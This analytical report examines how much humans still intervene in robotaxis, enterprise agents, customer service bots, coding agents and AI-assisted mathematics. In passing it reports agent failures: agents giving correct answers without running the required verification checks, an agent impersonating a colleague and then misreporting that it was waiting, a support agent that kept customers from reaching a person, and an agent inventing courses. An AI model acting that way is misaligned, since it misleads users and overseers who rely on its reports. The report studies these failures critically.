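Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, using 10 to 12 Model Ys, each with a safety monitor aboard. Tesla nevertheless says in its letter to Markey that it has operated "a fully autonomous rideshare service" there since that month.

Tesla has since moved many of its rides to cars with no human monitor on board, which it calls "unsupervised". Remote staff can still answer the cars' requests for help or, in rare cases, drive them.

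In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By September 3, the total had passed one million, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026).

On the same day, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency immediately opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the car as meeting federal safety standards. Without these controls, a passenger or police officer can't drive a stuck Cybercab away, so a remote operator or someone Tesla sends out has to move it.

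On December 2, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven ten million autonomous miles, but didn't say whether the total included supervised driving. If all the miles were unsupervised, the fleet must have averaged about 700,000 miles a week since early September. Its best week up to late October was 558,000 miles. NHTSA estimated the fleet at 1,000 robotaxis in October, and it had passed 1,300 by December 2, according to a crowd-sourced tracker cited by Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. That growth may have been fast enough to reach the required average, but it is at least as plausible that the total includes miles driven with a monitor aboard.

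Waymo's service is still much larger than Tesla's. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week without a human driver from April through June 2026. Musk declared that Tesla had won after it drove 438,000 unsupervised miles in Austin in one October week, compared with Waymo's 406,000, but he was comparing Tesla's best week in one city with Waymo's weekly average from the spring.

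### Crashes with a remote operator driving

Companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. By October 2026, Tesla had filed 36 robotaxi reports, and in five of them a remote operator was driving, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*:

- *Austin, July 2025.* A safety monitor couldn't get the car to proceed. The remote operator took over, turned left, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour.
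- *Austin, January 2026.* A remote operator took over to help the car navigate and crashed it.
- *Houston, May 2026.* The car hit a tree stump.
- *Dallas, August 2026.* The car was stuck between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. The operator drove forward and touched the SUV at about 0.4 miles per hour.
- *Austin, August 2026.* The operator was driving down an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster, and hit the dumpster at about 1 mile per hour.

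Tesla's reports identify the driver as remote in a coded field for only the last three crashes, so a search of that field alone would have missed the first two. Those two became known after Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions in May 2026.

Lambert points out that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, which is expected because the dataset contains only crashes. NHTSA would receive five reports whether operators took over 5,000 times and crashed five times or took over five times and crashed every time. If an operator backs a car out of a dead end without hitting anything, the takeover does not appear in the federal data. Tesla says it logs all remote actions, so it could supply the total number of takeovers.

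The five reports do show that Tesla uses remote operation on public roads and that the speed limit doesn't prevent collisions. Five of 36 is also a large share for something Tesla calls rare. Either takeovers are more common than "rare" suggests, or they are much riskier per mile than the software's own driving. The second explanation is quite plausible even if the operators are skilled, because they take over cars that are stuck in tight places and see the surroundings only through a video link.

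The number of reports where an operator was driving was still five in late November, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla. That month, Loynds (2026) reported eight Cybercab crashes in the car's first two months of service in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Without the miles driven, the severity of the crashes and who was at fault, that total is weak evidence of how safely the Cybercab drives or how much help it needs.

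### Can a car that takes advice be Level 4?

The companies replied to Markey that occasional advice doesn't make a vehicle less autonomous, because its software does all the driving. The SAE standard partly supports this argument, since it treats remote assistance as separate from driving.

One way to judge how much a vehicle depends on human helpers is to look at what it does when they don't respond. Aurora says it requires its trucks to stay safe in that case, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its cars can keep driving to a suitable place to stop if they lose contact. If these descriptions are accurate, the helpers keep the service running, but the vehicles don't depend on them to avoid a crash.

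Level 4 requires a vehicle to be able to pull over safely without help, so the companies' plans for a lost connection support their classification of the taxis as Level 4. Markey's office takes these plans as an admission that the vehicles rely on people. They do rely on people to finish some trips, and a taxi that pulled over every two miles would be useless even if it met the Level 4 requirement.

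The school bus case is harder for the companies to answer, because recognizing a stopped school bus and staying behind it is part of watching the road and responding to hazards. When a car acts on a person's answer about the bus, that person has done some of the driving task, even without touching the controls. One such case doesn't disqualify Waymo's whole service from Level 4, but it shows that "advice" can range from a routine check of the cabin to a judgment that children's safety depends on.

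Remote operation is driving, but Tesla could use it and still have a Level 4 system. If the software has already brought the car to a safe stop, an operator who then moves it 20 meters is doing a job that might otherwise need a tow truck. The Motorhead newsletter treats the five interventions as evidence against Tesla's claim to Level 4. A better test is whether the cars had stopped somewhere safe before the operators took over, and a count of crashes doesn't show that.

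A Level 4 label also doesn't show how much help a service uses. A fleet that requests advice every mile and one that requests it every thousand miles could both qualify. Markey's office is right that the first would be much less autonomous in the ordinary sense.

### What Waymo's safety record covers

Waymo has the strongest published safety record of the services discussed here. It told Markey that over its first 127 million fully autonomous miles, its cars were in 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Small errors in the comparison are unlikely to explain a difference that large.

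But Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on how it estimated the human crash rate. The comparison covers 127 million miles, less than half of the 271.3 million that Waymo had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Deaths alone are too rare to judge safety over that distance, because human drivers would have caused only one or two at the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles. The comparison also leaves out failures that injure nobody, such as blocking a street during a power cut or passing a school bus without hitting anyone.

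Nor can the record be transferred to Tesla, whose cars use different software and have driven far fewer miles without a monitor.

Waymo's safety record reflects cars and human agents working together, since agents were available throughout. That is the right measure for a passenger deciding whether to get in. Judging how safely the software would drive alone would require knowing how often an agent's answer changed what a car did, and what the car would have done without it. Markey asked Waymo for the first of these, and Waymo declined to provide it.

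## How far do business agents go before a person steps in?

About two-thirds of the builders of business agents who answered a 2025 survey said their agents take ten or fewer steps before a person intervenes. A step is a single action, such as searching a database or calling the model. Robotaxi companies would not answer a similar question from the Senate about how often their cars need help. According to product documents, business agents can run for much longer, and Salesforce reports that its agents have handled millions of customer inquiries. The best-documented agents mostly follow routines that people wrote.

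### What vendors promise and what users meet

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) sorted the advertised uses of 102 products sold as AI agents into three groups: operating other software for the user, creating things such as slide decks and websites, and doing research and giving recommendations. They included any consumer product marketed as an agent, whether or not it acted like one, so their collection shows what buyers are told rather than what the products do.

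They then watched 31 people try two agents that do take actions, OpenAI's Operator and a rival called Manus. None of the participants had used an agent before. Each had two 20-minute sessions on tasks such as planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, or deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The researchers chose tasks they had already confirmed were easy enough for the agents. Most participants finished them and liked the agents, but they ran into five barriers:

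- *Unclear abilities.* Participants didn't know what the agents could do or how much to write in the first prompt. When Operator asked one of them to take over and sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought it wanted a person to make the slides: "you're throwing the job back at me".
- *Trust taken for granted.* Some participants didn't want to hand over passwords. One complained that the agent had picked a hotel room without asking about beds or views.
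- *One way of working.* Some people wanted to shape every slide and others wanted only the result. The agents tended to assume that the user wanted little involvement, and participants asked for a pause button.
- *Too much to read and write.* Progress logs buried the important events, and participants struggled to put their preferences into words.
- *Poor self-assessment.* The agents got stuck without recognizing it, and Manus recommended courses that did not exist.

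Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error. Operator generally froze without an error message, so some participants blamed the website or themselves. A person supervising an agent can't step in if they don't realize it has stopped.

The study shows that beginners had to do more than the advertising suggests, even on easy tasks. It is weaker evidence about agents inside companies, where engineers usually connect the accounts in advance and staff use the same agent every day. OpenAI has also since merged Operator into ChatGPT Agent.

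### What builders say their agents do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that build agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 described a system in production or in a pilot, and 60 of these said how many steps their system takes before it needs human input. Twenty-eight (47 percent) said one to four steps and 13 said five to ten, so 68 percent reported ten steps or fewer. Ten said tens of steps, and only four had set no limit.

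The question was about steps within a subtask, so an agent that handles several subtasks in a row may take many more than ten steps over a whole job, with a person involved between subtasks. Prototypes and research systems ran longer than deployed ones. Teams told the interviewers that they limit steps to keep the agent reliable and to control time and cost. The step counts therefore measure how much autonomy companies allow, which may be less than the agents could handle.

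In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, people had also fixed the workflow in advance. One team's agent helps clinicians prepare and obtain insurance approval for treatment:

1. The agent looks up what the patient's insurance covers.
2. It reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary. Here the model has some freedom, since it judges whether a medical report meets the conditions.
3. It identifies risks in the request.
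4. Clinical staff, such as nurses, check the output and remain responsible for the result.

The team chose the order of the steps, known as the scaffolding, and the agent cannot choose a different approach. Within each step, the model reads documents and makes judgments, which is useful work that ordinary scripts do badly. But an advertisement saying that an agent "handles insurance approvals" would suggest that someone can give it a patient's file and a goal and leave the rest to the software.

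The insurance team has good reason to keep people at the end of the process. A programmer can test code within seconds, but a mistake in an approval request may go unnoticed until the insurer delays its decision or the company loses money.

Seventy-four percent of the 31 builders who answered a question about evaluation relied on people to judge their agent's work. That figure includes testing during development, so it isn't the share of outputs that people check. About half also used a second model as a judge. All the interviewed teams that did so combined it with human review, sending low-scoring answers to a person, much as Amazon does with uncertain shopping sessions. People also check a sample of the answers that passed, for example 5 percent. At that rate, if the judge passed 800 of 1,000 answers, people would review the other 200 and 40 of those that passed, or 24 percent of the total.

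Some teams also limit what an agent can change. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access, so an agent could run for a hundred steps without changing anything. One such agent investigates faults in computer systems and proposes repairs, but engineers decide which to carry out.

### What the products permit

Vendors' documents describe agents that act more independently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent products as of the end of 2025, using public information and letters from developers. Thirteen were platforms on which businesses build agents. The researchers rated autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles, from operator (Level 1) to observer (Level 5).

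Business platforms had one autonomy rating for designing an agent and another for running it. During design, the platform works at Level 1 or 2, because a person chooses the triggers, actions and limits, sometimes with suggestions from AI. Once deployed, the agent often runs at Levels 3 to 5. It may start when an email arrives or a database changes and finish with nobody involved. Staufer and colleagues name six platforms that allow this: Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit.

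These findings seem to contradict the survey because the two studies measured different things. Staufer and colleagues read about what each product permits, without testing any, and rated the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. Pan and colleagues asked builders what their own systems do. A company can buy a platform that permits Level 5 and still have an employee approve every message.

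*HubSpot Breeze*, one of the products in the Index, requires approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically can work in the background without approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements: a person approves each consequential action beforehand, a person reviews the results afterward, or the agent runs alone until a warning sign, such as an irreversible action, makes it stop and ask. Organizations can choose a different arrangement for each task and each tool, so a product's maximum level of autonomy is a poor guide to how a particular customer uses it.

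The samples also differ, and neither represents all business agents. The Index included only general-purpose products that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, so it left out the least autonomous ones. The survey reached builders through conferences, online courses and the researchers' networks, and many of their systems did a single job.

A short job can also be fully unattended. Suppose an agent starts when an email arrives, then looks up the customer, picks a category and files the message, with nobody approving any of these three steps. Staufer and colleagues would place it near Level 5, while its builder might well answer "one to four steps". Both would be right, because the levels describe what the user does while the agent works, regardless of how many steps it takes.

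### Why teams limit the steps

Small errors add up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, errors are independent and nobody repairs them, then all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. At 99 percent reliability per step:

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90 \qquad\qquad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

An agent that gets 99 of 100 steps right would therefore finish nine in ten of its ten-step tasks but fail most of its hundred-step tasks. The result is very sensitive to the reliability of each step:

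| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting an agent's error rate to a tenth lets it complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. An improvement in a model that looks modest can therefore make an impractical task routine.

Checking has a similar effect. If a check catches and repairs a share $c$ of the errors before they do harm, the chance of success becomes:

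$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a hundred-step task about 37 percent of the time. Adding a check that repairs nine in ten errors raises that to about 90 percent, the same gain as using a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

A person doesn't have to inspect every step to get most of this benefit. Suppose someone reviews each block of ten steps and repairs nine in ten of the faulty blocks. A hundred-step task then succeeds about 91 percent of the time, with ten reviews instead of a hundred. This is a good argument for stopping after about ten steps, provided the reviewer can see the mistakes and the agent hasn't already done something irreversible.

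Because real errors are not independent, the simple calculation can be too pessimistic. If an agent completely misunderstands one hundred-step task in a hundred and does the other 99 perfectly, its average reliability per step is 99 percent, but it also finishes 99 percent of the tasks. The calculation explains why longer tasks are riskier, but a company can't use it to predict how a particular agent will do.

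It is harder to tell how well agents correct their own mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but in 88 percent of those, no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but none of the responses removed it.

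In one example the paper discusses, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Waiting for a reply is reasonable, but the agent failed because it made a few bad decisions near the start and never went back to check them.

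We can't tell from the 95 runs how often agents recover, because a run in which the agent fixed its mistake would usually have succeeded and so not been collected. Going back to a saved state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Wang and colleagues found it more promising to have an independent judge read the evidence the agent neglected, and to check the agent's beliefs against its surroundings.

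Mistakes are also hard to undo once an agent has acted outside its own software. A company can restore the agent's memory to an earlier point, but this doesn't reverse a payment the agent has already sent, and the restored agent may send it again. Developers can reduce the risk of duplicate payments by designing tools so that repeating a request has no further effect.

An agent can reach the correct answer without doing the work properly. *One Step at a Time* (2026) tested agents on a benchmark modeled on the identity checks that banks make on customers. In 31 to 49 percent of the cases they answered correctly, the agents had run none of the required verification tools. Those answers would count as successes in an ordinary accuracy score, but a bank that has to show its checks to a regulator couldn't use them.

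*One Step at a Time* proposes confining the model to the current step of the procedure, so that the surrounding software controls what happens next. This makes the process predictable, but not always safer. Capable models became slightly less accurate overall, and in procedures with many branches they gave fewer answers that were both correct and based on the required checks, because they could no longer look ahead.

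### Customer service

The best published figures on how often people take over come from customer service, and the most detailed are from Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment on the company's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024, with 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose which workers would supervise an AI agent. The agent handled only standardized problems, which made up 5.8 percent of chats, and each of its chats had a human supervisor who could take over.

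The researchers compared 11,069 chats that the agent started with similar chats that people handled from beginning to end:

| What happened | Share of agent's chats | Length of chat | Customer rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent's abilities, and a person took over | 44.1% | 19% longer | No clear change |
| Software flagged an unhappy customer, and a person took over | 8.6% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower |
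| The supervisor took over before any alert | 12.3% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower |
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower |

The agent finished 35 percent of the chats it was eligible for, but so few were eligible that this was roughly 2 percent of all chats. A company could truthfully advertise the 35 percent figure, and a reader could easily think it applied to all customer service.

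Customers whose chats the agent finished alone were no more likely to contact Taobao again about the same problem within a week, so the agent seems to have solved their problems about as well as people did. The researchers suspect that customers disliked its style. Outcomes were worse when software called in a person only after the customer had become upset. Workers in those chats sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers.

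Alibaba's agent ran on 2024 technology, and its successors probably need less help. The experiment is still a good model for reporting on such systems because it gives the share of chats the agent was allowed to take, the share it finished, the reasons people stepped in, and whether customers came back.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five newer agents at Nubank, a Latin American digital bank with over 100 million users. One answers the question "Where is my card?" Staff turned the procedure for human employees into a routine for the agent, which has three tools. It greets the customer, retrieves the tracking data, compares it with the expected delivery date, asks questions suited to the type of address and, if necessary, offers a new card. It transfers the conversation to a person if the situation falls outside the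 routine, if it can't get the data or if it has low confidence in its answer.

The share of customers who solved their card-delivery problem without a person was 29 percentage points higher with a later version of Nubank's system than with the earlier one. Gupta and colleagues don't give the resulting share, so it's unclear how many customers still need a person. Part of the gain came from wider permissions, since the earlier system could only search help pages and transfer customers, while later versions could send a replacement card themselves. A company can therefore lower its escalation rate by letting its agent do more, even if the model is no better.

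Customer satisfaction was 10 points lower with the card-delivery agent than with expert staff, and 23.6 points lower with the agent that helps with overdue debts. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise an agent's satisfaction score by sending hard cases and frustrated customers to people, but this reduces automation. Either the satisfaction score or the automation rate alone can therefore make an agent look better than it is.

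Companies can test whether an agent hands over to a person when it should. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and routes their cases. More than 90 percent of its handoffs were justified (precision), and it caught more than 90 percent of the cases that needed one (recall). At 90 percent recall, the agent would fail to hand off 100 of every 1,000 customers who needed a person.

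The software company Salesforce uses its own product, Agentforce, on its help site and has given different accounts of how often conversations are handed to people. Bernard Slowey, who runs the site, said the share had fallen from 26 percent at launch to 5 percent, according to *Salesforce Crosses 1 Million Agentforce Conversations*. But he told VentureBeat that the company had once celebrated a rate of 1 percent, until staff read the conversations and found frustrated customers asking for a person while the agent "kept trying". Salesforce then let the rate rise to about 5 percent. Both accounts can be true if the rate fell from 26 percent to 1 percent, then rose to 5.

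A low handoff rate can mean that an agent is solving problems or that customers can't get past it. In July 2025, Salesforce said that Agentforce resolved 85 percent of queries and passed on 5 percent, according to ITWeb. The other 10 percent were neither resolved nor passed on, perhaps because customers gave up. Support cases fell by only 5 percent, so many of the resolved queries were probably questions that customers would otherwise have answered themselves from the help pages.

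More recent figures cover more conversations but are no clearer. Engage Evolution's *Salesforce Flips the Support Script* (2026), citing an April announcement by Salesforce, gives a resolution rate of 63 percent over 2.6 million conversations. The decline from 85 percent could reflect harder questions or a stricter definition of "resolved", so it isn't good evidence that the agent got worse. Fisher's *Salesforce’s AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* (2026) reports that by late May, Agentforce had handled 4 million inquiries on the help site and a phone line, twice as many as human staff. But the inquiries agents handle may be much simpler than those that reach a person. According to CX Dive, chief executive Marc Benioff has said that there is "a lot that cannot be resolved" by agents and has to go to people.

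The definition of "resolved" now also affects what companies pay. Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Announces Pre-Packaged Agentforce Help Agent with Pay-Per-Resolution Pricing Model* describes a version of Agentforce that companies pay for only when it resolves an issue by itself. Buyers should ask whether an issue counts as resolved if the customer leaves without an answer or calls back the next day.

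In early 2024, the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing work equivalent to 700 full-time agents after a month in use (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna later reported that customer service cost it $0.19 per transaction in early 2025, down from $0.32 two years before, though CX Dive (2025) described the company as still working out the balance between AI and human service.

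Klarna's accounts show savings, but the company still has staff and other costs. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $58 million on customer service and operations, up from $51 million a year earlier, while its transaction and service revenue grew from $604 million to $707 million (Klarna, 2026). The spending therefore fell only from 8.4 to 8.2 percent of that revenue. It also covers operations other than customer service, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim about 700 agents. None of these figures shows how often the assistant hands a chat to a person.

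### Have agents gone further since 2025?

More companies use agents than in 2025, but newer surveys still find people involved in most of the work. Salesforce reports that 66 percent of customer service organizations used agentic AI in 2026, up from 39 percent a year earlier. In Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026*, half of agent projects were in production for limited uses or departments, and 23 percent were in mature use across a whole company. These figures measure adoption and give little evidence of how long the agents work alone.

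ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. It surveyed 740 senior executives at companies with over $1 billion in revenue and found that most of their AI spending went to workflows in which people assist or validate the software. Only 13 percent said they could easily tell a real agent from an assistant or a simple chatbot. This difficulty weakens every survey that asks executives about their "agents", since agent washing may have shaped what they count as one. Salesforce, Dynatrace and ChapsVision all sell software in this market.

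The most informative recent survey, reported in *Beyond Automation* (2026), covers only penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and find weaknesses. Of 159 testers who used language models, 69.2 percent reported having to intervene at key decision points. Another 14.5 percent intervened frequently, 3.1 percent continuously, and 13.2 percent not at all. Three-quarters substantially checked the model's findings before building on them.

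Sixty of these testers mainly gave the software a goal and some limits, then let it plan and carry out many steps. That is much more freedom than the insurance-approval agent has, but 46 of the 60 still had to step in at times. Some testers would keep a person involved even if the software could do all the technical work, so human involvement doesn't always mean an agent has reached the limit of its abilities.

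Regulated companies have another reason to limit what agents do on their own. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) argues that these companies must record every autonomous action and be able to defend it to an auditor, which currently costs too much. A more capable model won't remove that cost unless it also produces better records.

None of these newer surveys measures how many steps an agent takes before it needs a person, so the ten-step figure may well be out of date. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need, has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Asking the same builders the 2025 question again would show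 how much of that improvement companies have turned into longer unsupervised work.

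## How much do people contribute when AI writes code or does research?

In everyday coding, people mostly give AI short pieces of work and stay available to step in, though some let it run for much longer. In the best-known AI research results of 2026, people generally chose the problems and AI did most of the detailed work. How much people guided that work varied widely. Better figures exist for coding than for most kinds of business software, because a company that makes a coding agent can record when the agent starts and stops and what users do in between.

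### How long a coding agent works before it stops

The most detailed figures come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its own models. It covers sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 998,481 tool calls from products that other developers build on its model Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or running a program.

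For Claude Code, the main measure is *turn duration*, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a failing program. The agent works for three minutes, asks which of two fixes the user prefers, and works for five more minutes after the user answers. That job took two turns, and the longer one lasted five minutes.

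The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic could truthfully advertise an agent that works alone for 45 minutes, but a typical turn is about a sixtieth as long.

Turn duration is a rough measure of autonomy, for several reasons:

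- A faster model finishes sooner. Anthropic offers a mode of one model that produces output 2.5 times as fast, which could cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes without any change in what the user delegates.
- An agent can divide a job among several subagents that work at the same time, which also shortens the turn.
- Users may attempt harder tasks as they gain confidence, which lengthens turns.
- New users tend to give the agent less freedom. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter over the same period.
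- A long turn may have an attentive user watching all of it, or nobody at all.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Claude Code users must approve each action by default, but they can switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used the product around ten times.

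These two trends are consistent if users are changing how they supervise. Suppose each turn involves ten actions. Over 20 turns, a new user who approves every action gives 200 approvals and interrupts once. An experienced user with auto-approval gives none and interrupts about twice. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but steps in only about two times in total, compared with 201 for the new user.

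Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent. This is plausible, but users interrupt only when they notice a problem, so the data can't distinguish someone who watched for half an hour and saw nothing wrong from someone who walked away. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder work.

People often contribute information that the agent lacks. Among the interruptions Anthropic analyzed, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of its stops). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Counting only interruptions would therefore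 miss a large part of what people do.

In the sample of tool calls, 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. Claude made these classifications. When Anthropic checked some by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a message from a person might be something the agent was moderating rather than an instruction. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, but they cover only the involvement visible in the data. A customer's employees may review the results later, where Anthropic can't see them.

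The 73 percent is also a share of actions, not jobs. If one supervised coding job makes 99 tool calls and one unattended job makes a single call to send an email, a person is involved in 99 percent of the calls but only half of the jobs. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where long series of file edits are common.

People were less involved in harder tasks. They had some part in 87 percent of the tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users who give the AI more freedom.

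### Could the agents have done more alone?

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant *deployment overhang*, meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than users grant them. One main piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that users were learning to trust abilities the models already had. The other is that, among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

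Neither result shows how large the overhang is. Users move to a new model gradually, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, so a jump in ability could still have produced a fairly smooth line. The models also changed during the months the staff figures cover. Employees may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help, in which case their trust was keeping pace with its abilities. Running the same tasks with and without the usual supervision would be a more direct test.

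METR, a research organization that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile of turn duration in Claude Code was about 42 minutes, roughly a seventh as long. This ratio doesn't measure the overhang between what the model can do and what users let it do, because METR's figure is based on how long a person would take, while turn duration is how long the model worked.

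But METR measures how long a task would take a person, while turn duration measures how long the agent runs. If an agent finishes a five-hour task in 30 minutes, METR counts five hours and turn duration counts half an hour. METR also tests models without human help or real consequences, and half of the attempts fail at the quoted length, so a user who cares about the result has good reason to step in sooner. Anthropic warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable, yet it also says that together they suggest users give models less freedom than they can handle. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it.

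Anthropic's data end in early 2026, and much stronger models have come out since. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also sorts coding agents by turn duration, without defining autonomy, so a faster agent could look less autonomous there too. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt, Scholl and Martin, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which Anthropic let 1,000 agents work on a mathematical proof for 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. The experiment reveals little about everyday use, but it is good evidence that agents can work together for more than a day when a company prepares the job and lets them.

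### Who did what in four mathematical results

A discovery that a laboratory credits to its AI can involve at least six jobs: choosing the problem, supplying the approach, splitting up the work, carrying it out, checking the result and explaining it to others. A person or an AI could do each one. Mathematics is a useful field for separating these jobs because several participants in recent results have described their part.

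Two of the results below are new. One is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026. The other is a faster method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. The remaining two are *formalizations*, in which agents translated people's existing proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

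| Job | Riemann hypothesis | Minimum spanning tree | Fermat's Last Theorem (September) | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge | Presumably the authors | An Anthropic researcher | Axiom Math |
| Supplying the approach | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | AI, for the main ideas | Mathematicians, in earlier work | Mathematicians, in earlier work, with some repairs |
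| Splitting the work | Unclear | Unclear | Agents, on a platform people designed | People drew up the first plan and directed the agents |
| Executing | Mostly Claude | Mostly AI; the authors simplified the result | Dozens of agents | Dozens of agents |
| Checking | Lean; outside mathematicians ran further checks | The authors | Lean | Lean |
| Explaining | Unfinished | The authors | People had already explained the original proof | People had already explained the original proof; Axiom described the repairs |

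Alpöge had planned since student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis. By Alpöge's account, the proof grew out of two different ideas that worked together in a simpler setting. Alpöge guided the work toward a similar situation for the Riemann hypothesis itself, and Claude then took the lead, proposing steps Alpöge had not foreseen and handling mathematics Alpöge had not mastered. "AI proved the Riemann hypothesis" is a fair summary of the later stages, but it omits the specialist who knew the field well enough to choose a promising place to start.

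The minimum-spanning-tree result seems to have needed much less guidance. Earlier methods that made random choices could run in time proportional to the size of the network, and the best method without them came extremely close. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, removed the need for randomness. In a passage quoted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), they write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra), with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the argument carefully, then simplified and clarified it.

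Researchers have little reason to give away credit for solving a decades-old problem, so their account is more believable than a similar statement from a company selling the model. But "minimal" could mean one prompt or twenty suggestions about which direction to take. Publishing the prompts would show which it was.

In an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, in August 2026, Claude had almost no human guidance. Anthropic reports that an employee mostly sent it encouragement such as "keep going". Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 subordinate agents to vet its approaches. Claude reached a new partial result, had other agents look for errors and counterexamples, and recommended that a human number theorist check the findings, which Alpöge and a colleague did.

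The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that none of the August approaches could lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. That proof came three months later, with a specialist's guidance. Two attempts are too few to show that the guidance was why the second succeeded, especially since Alpöge could also use what AI had found in the meantime.

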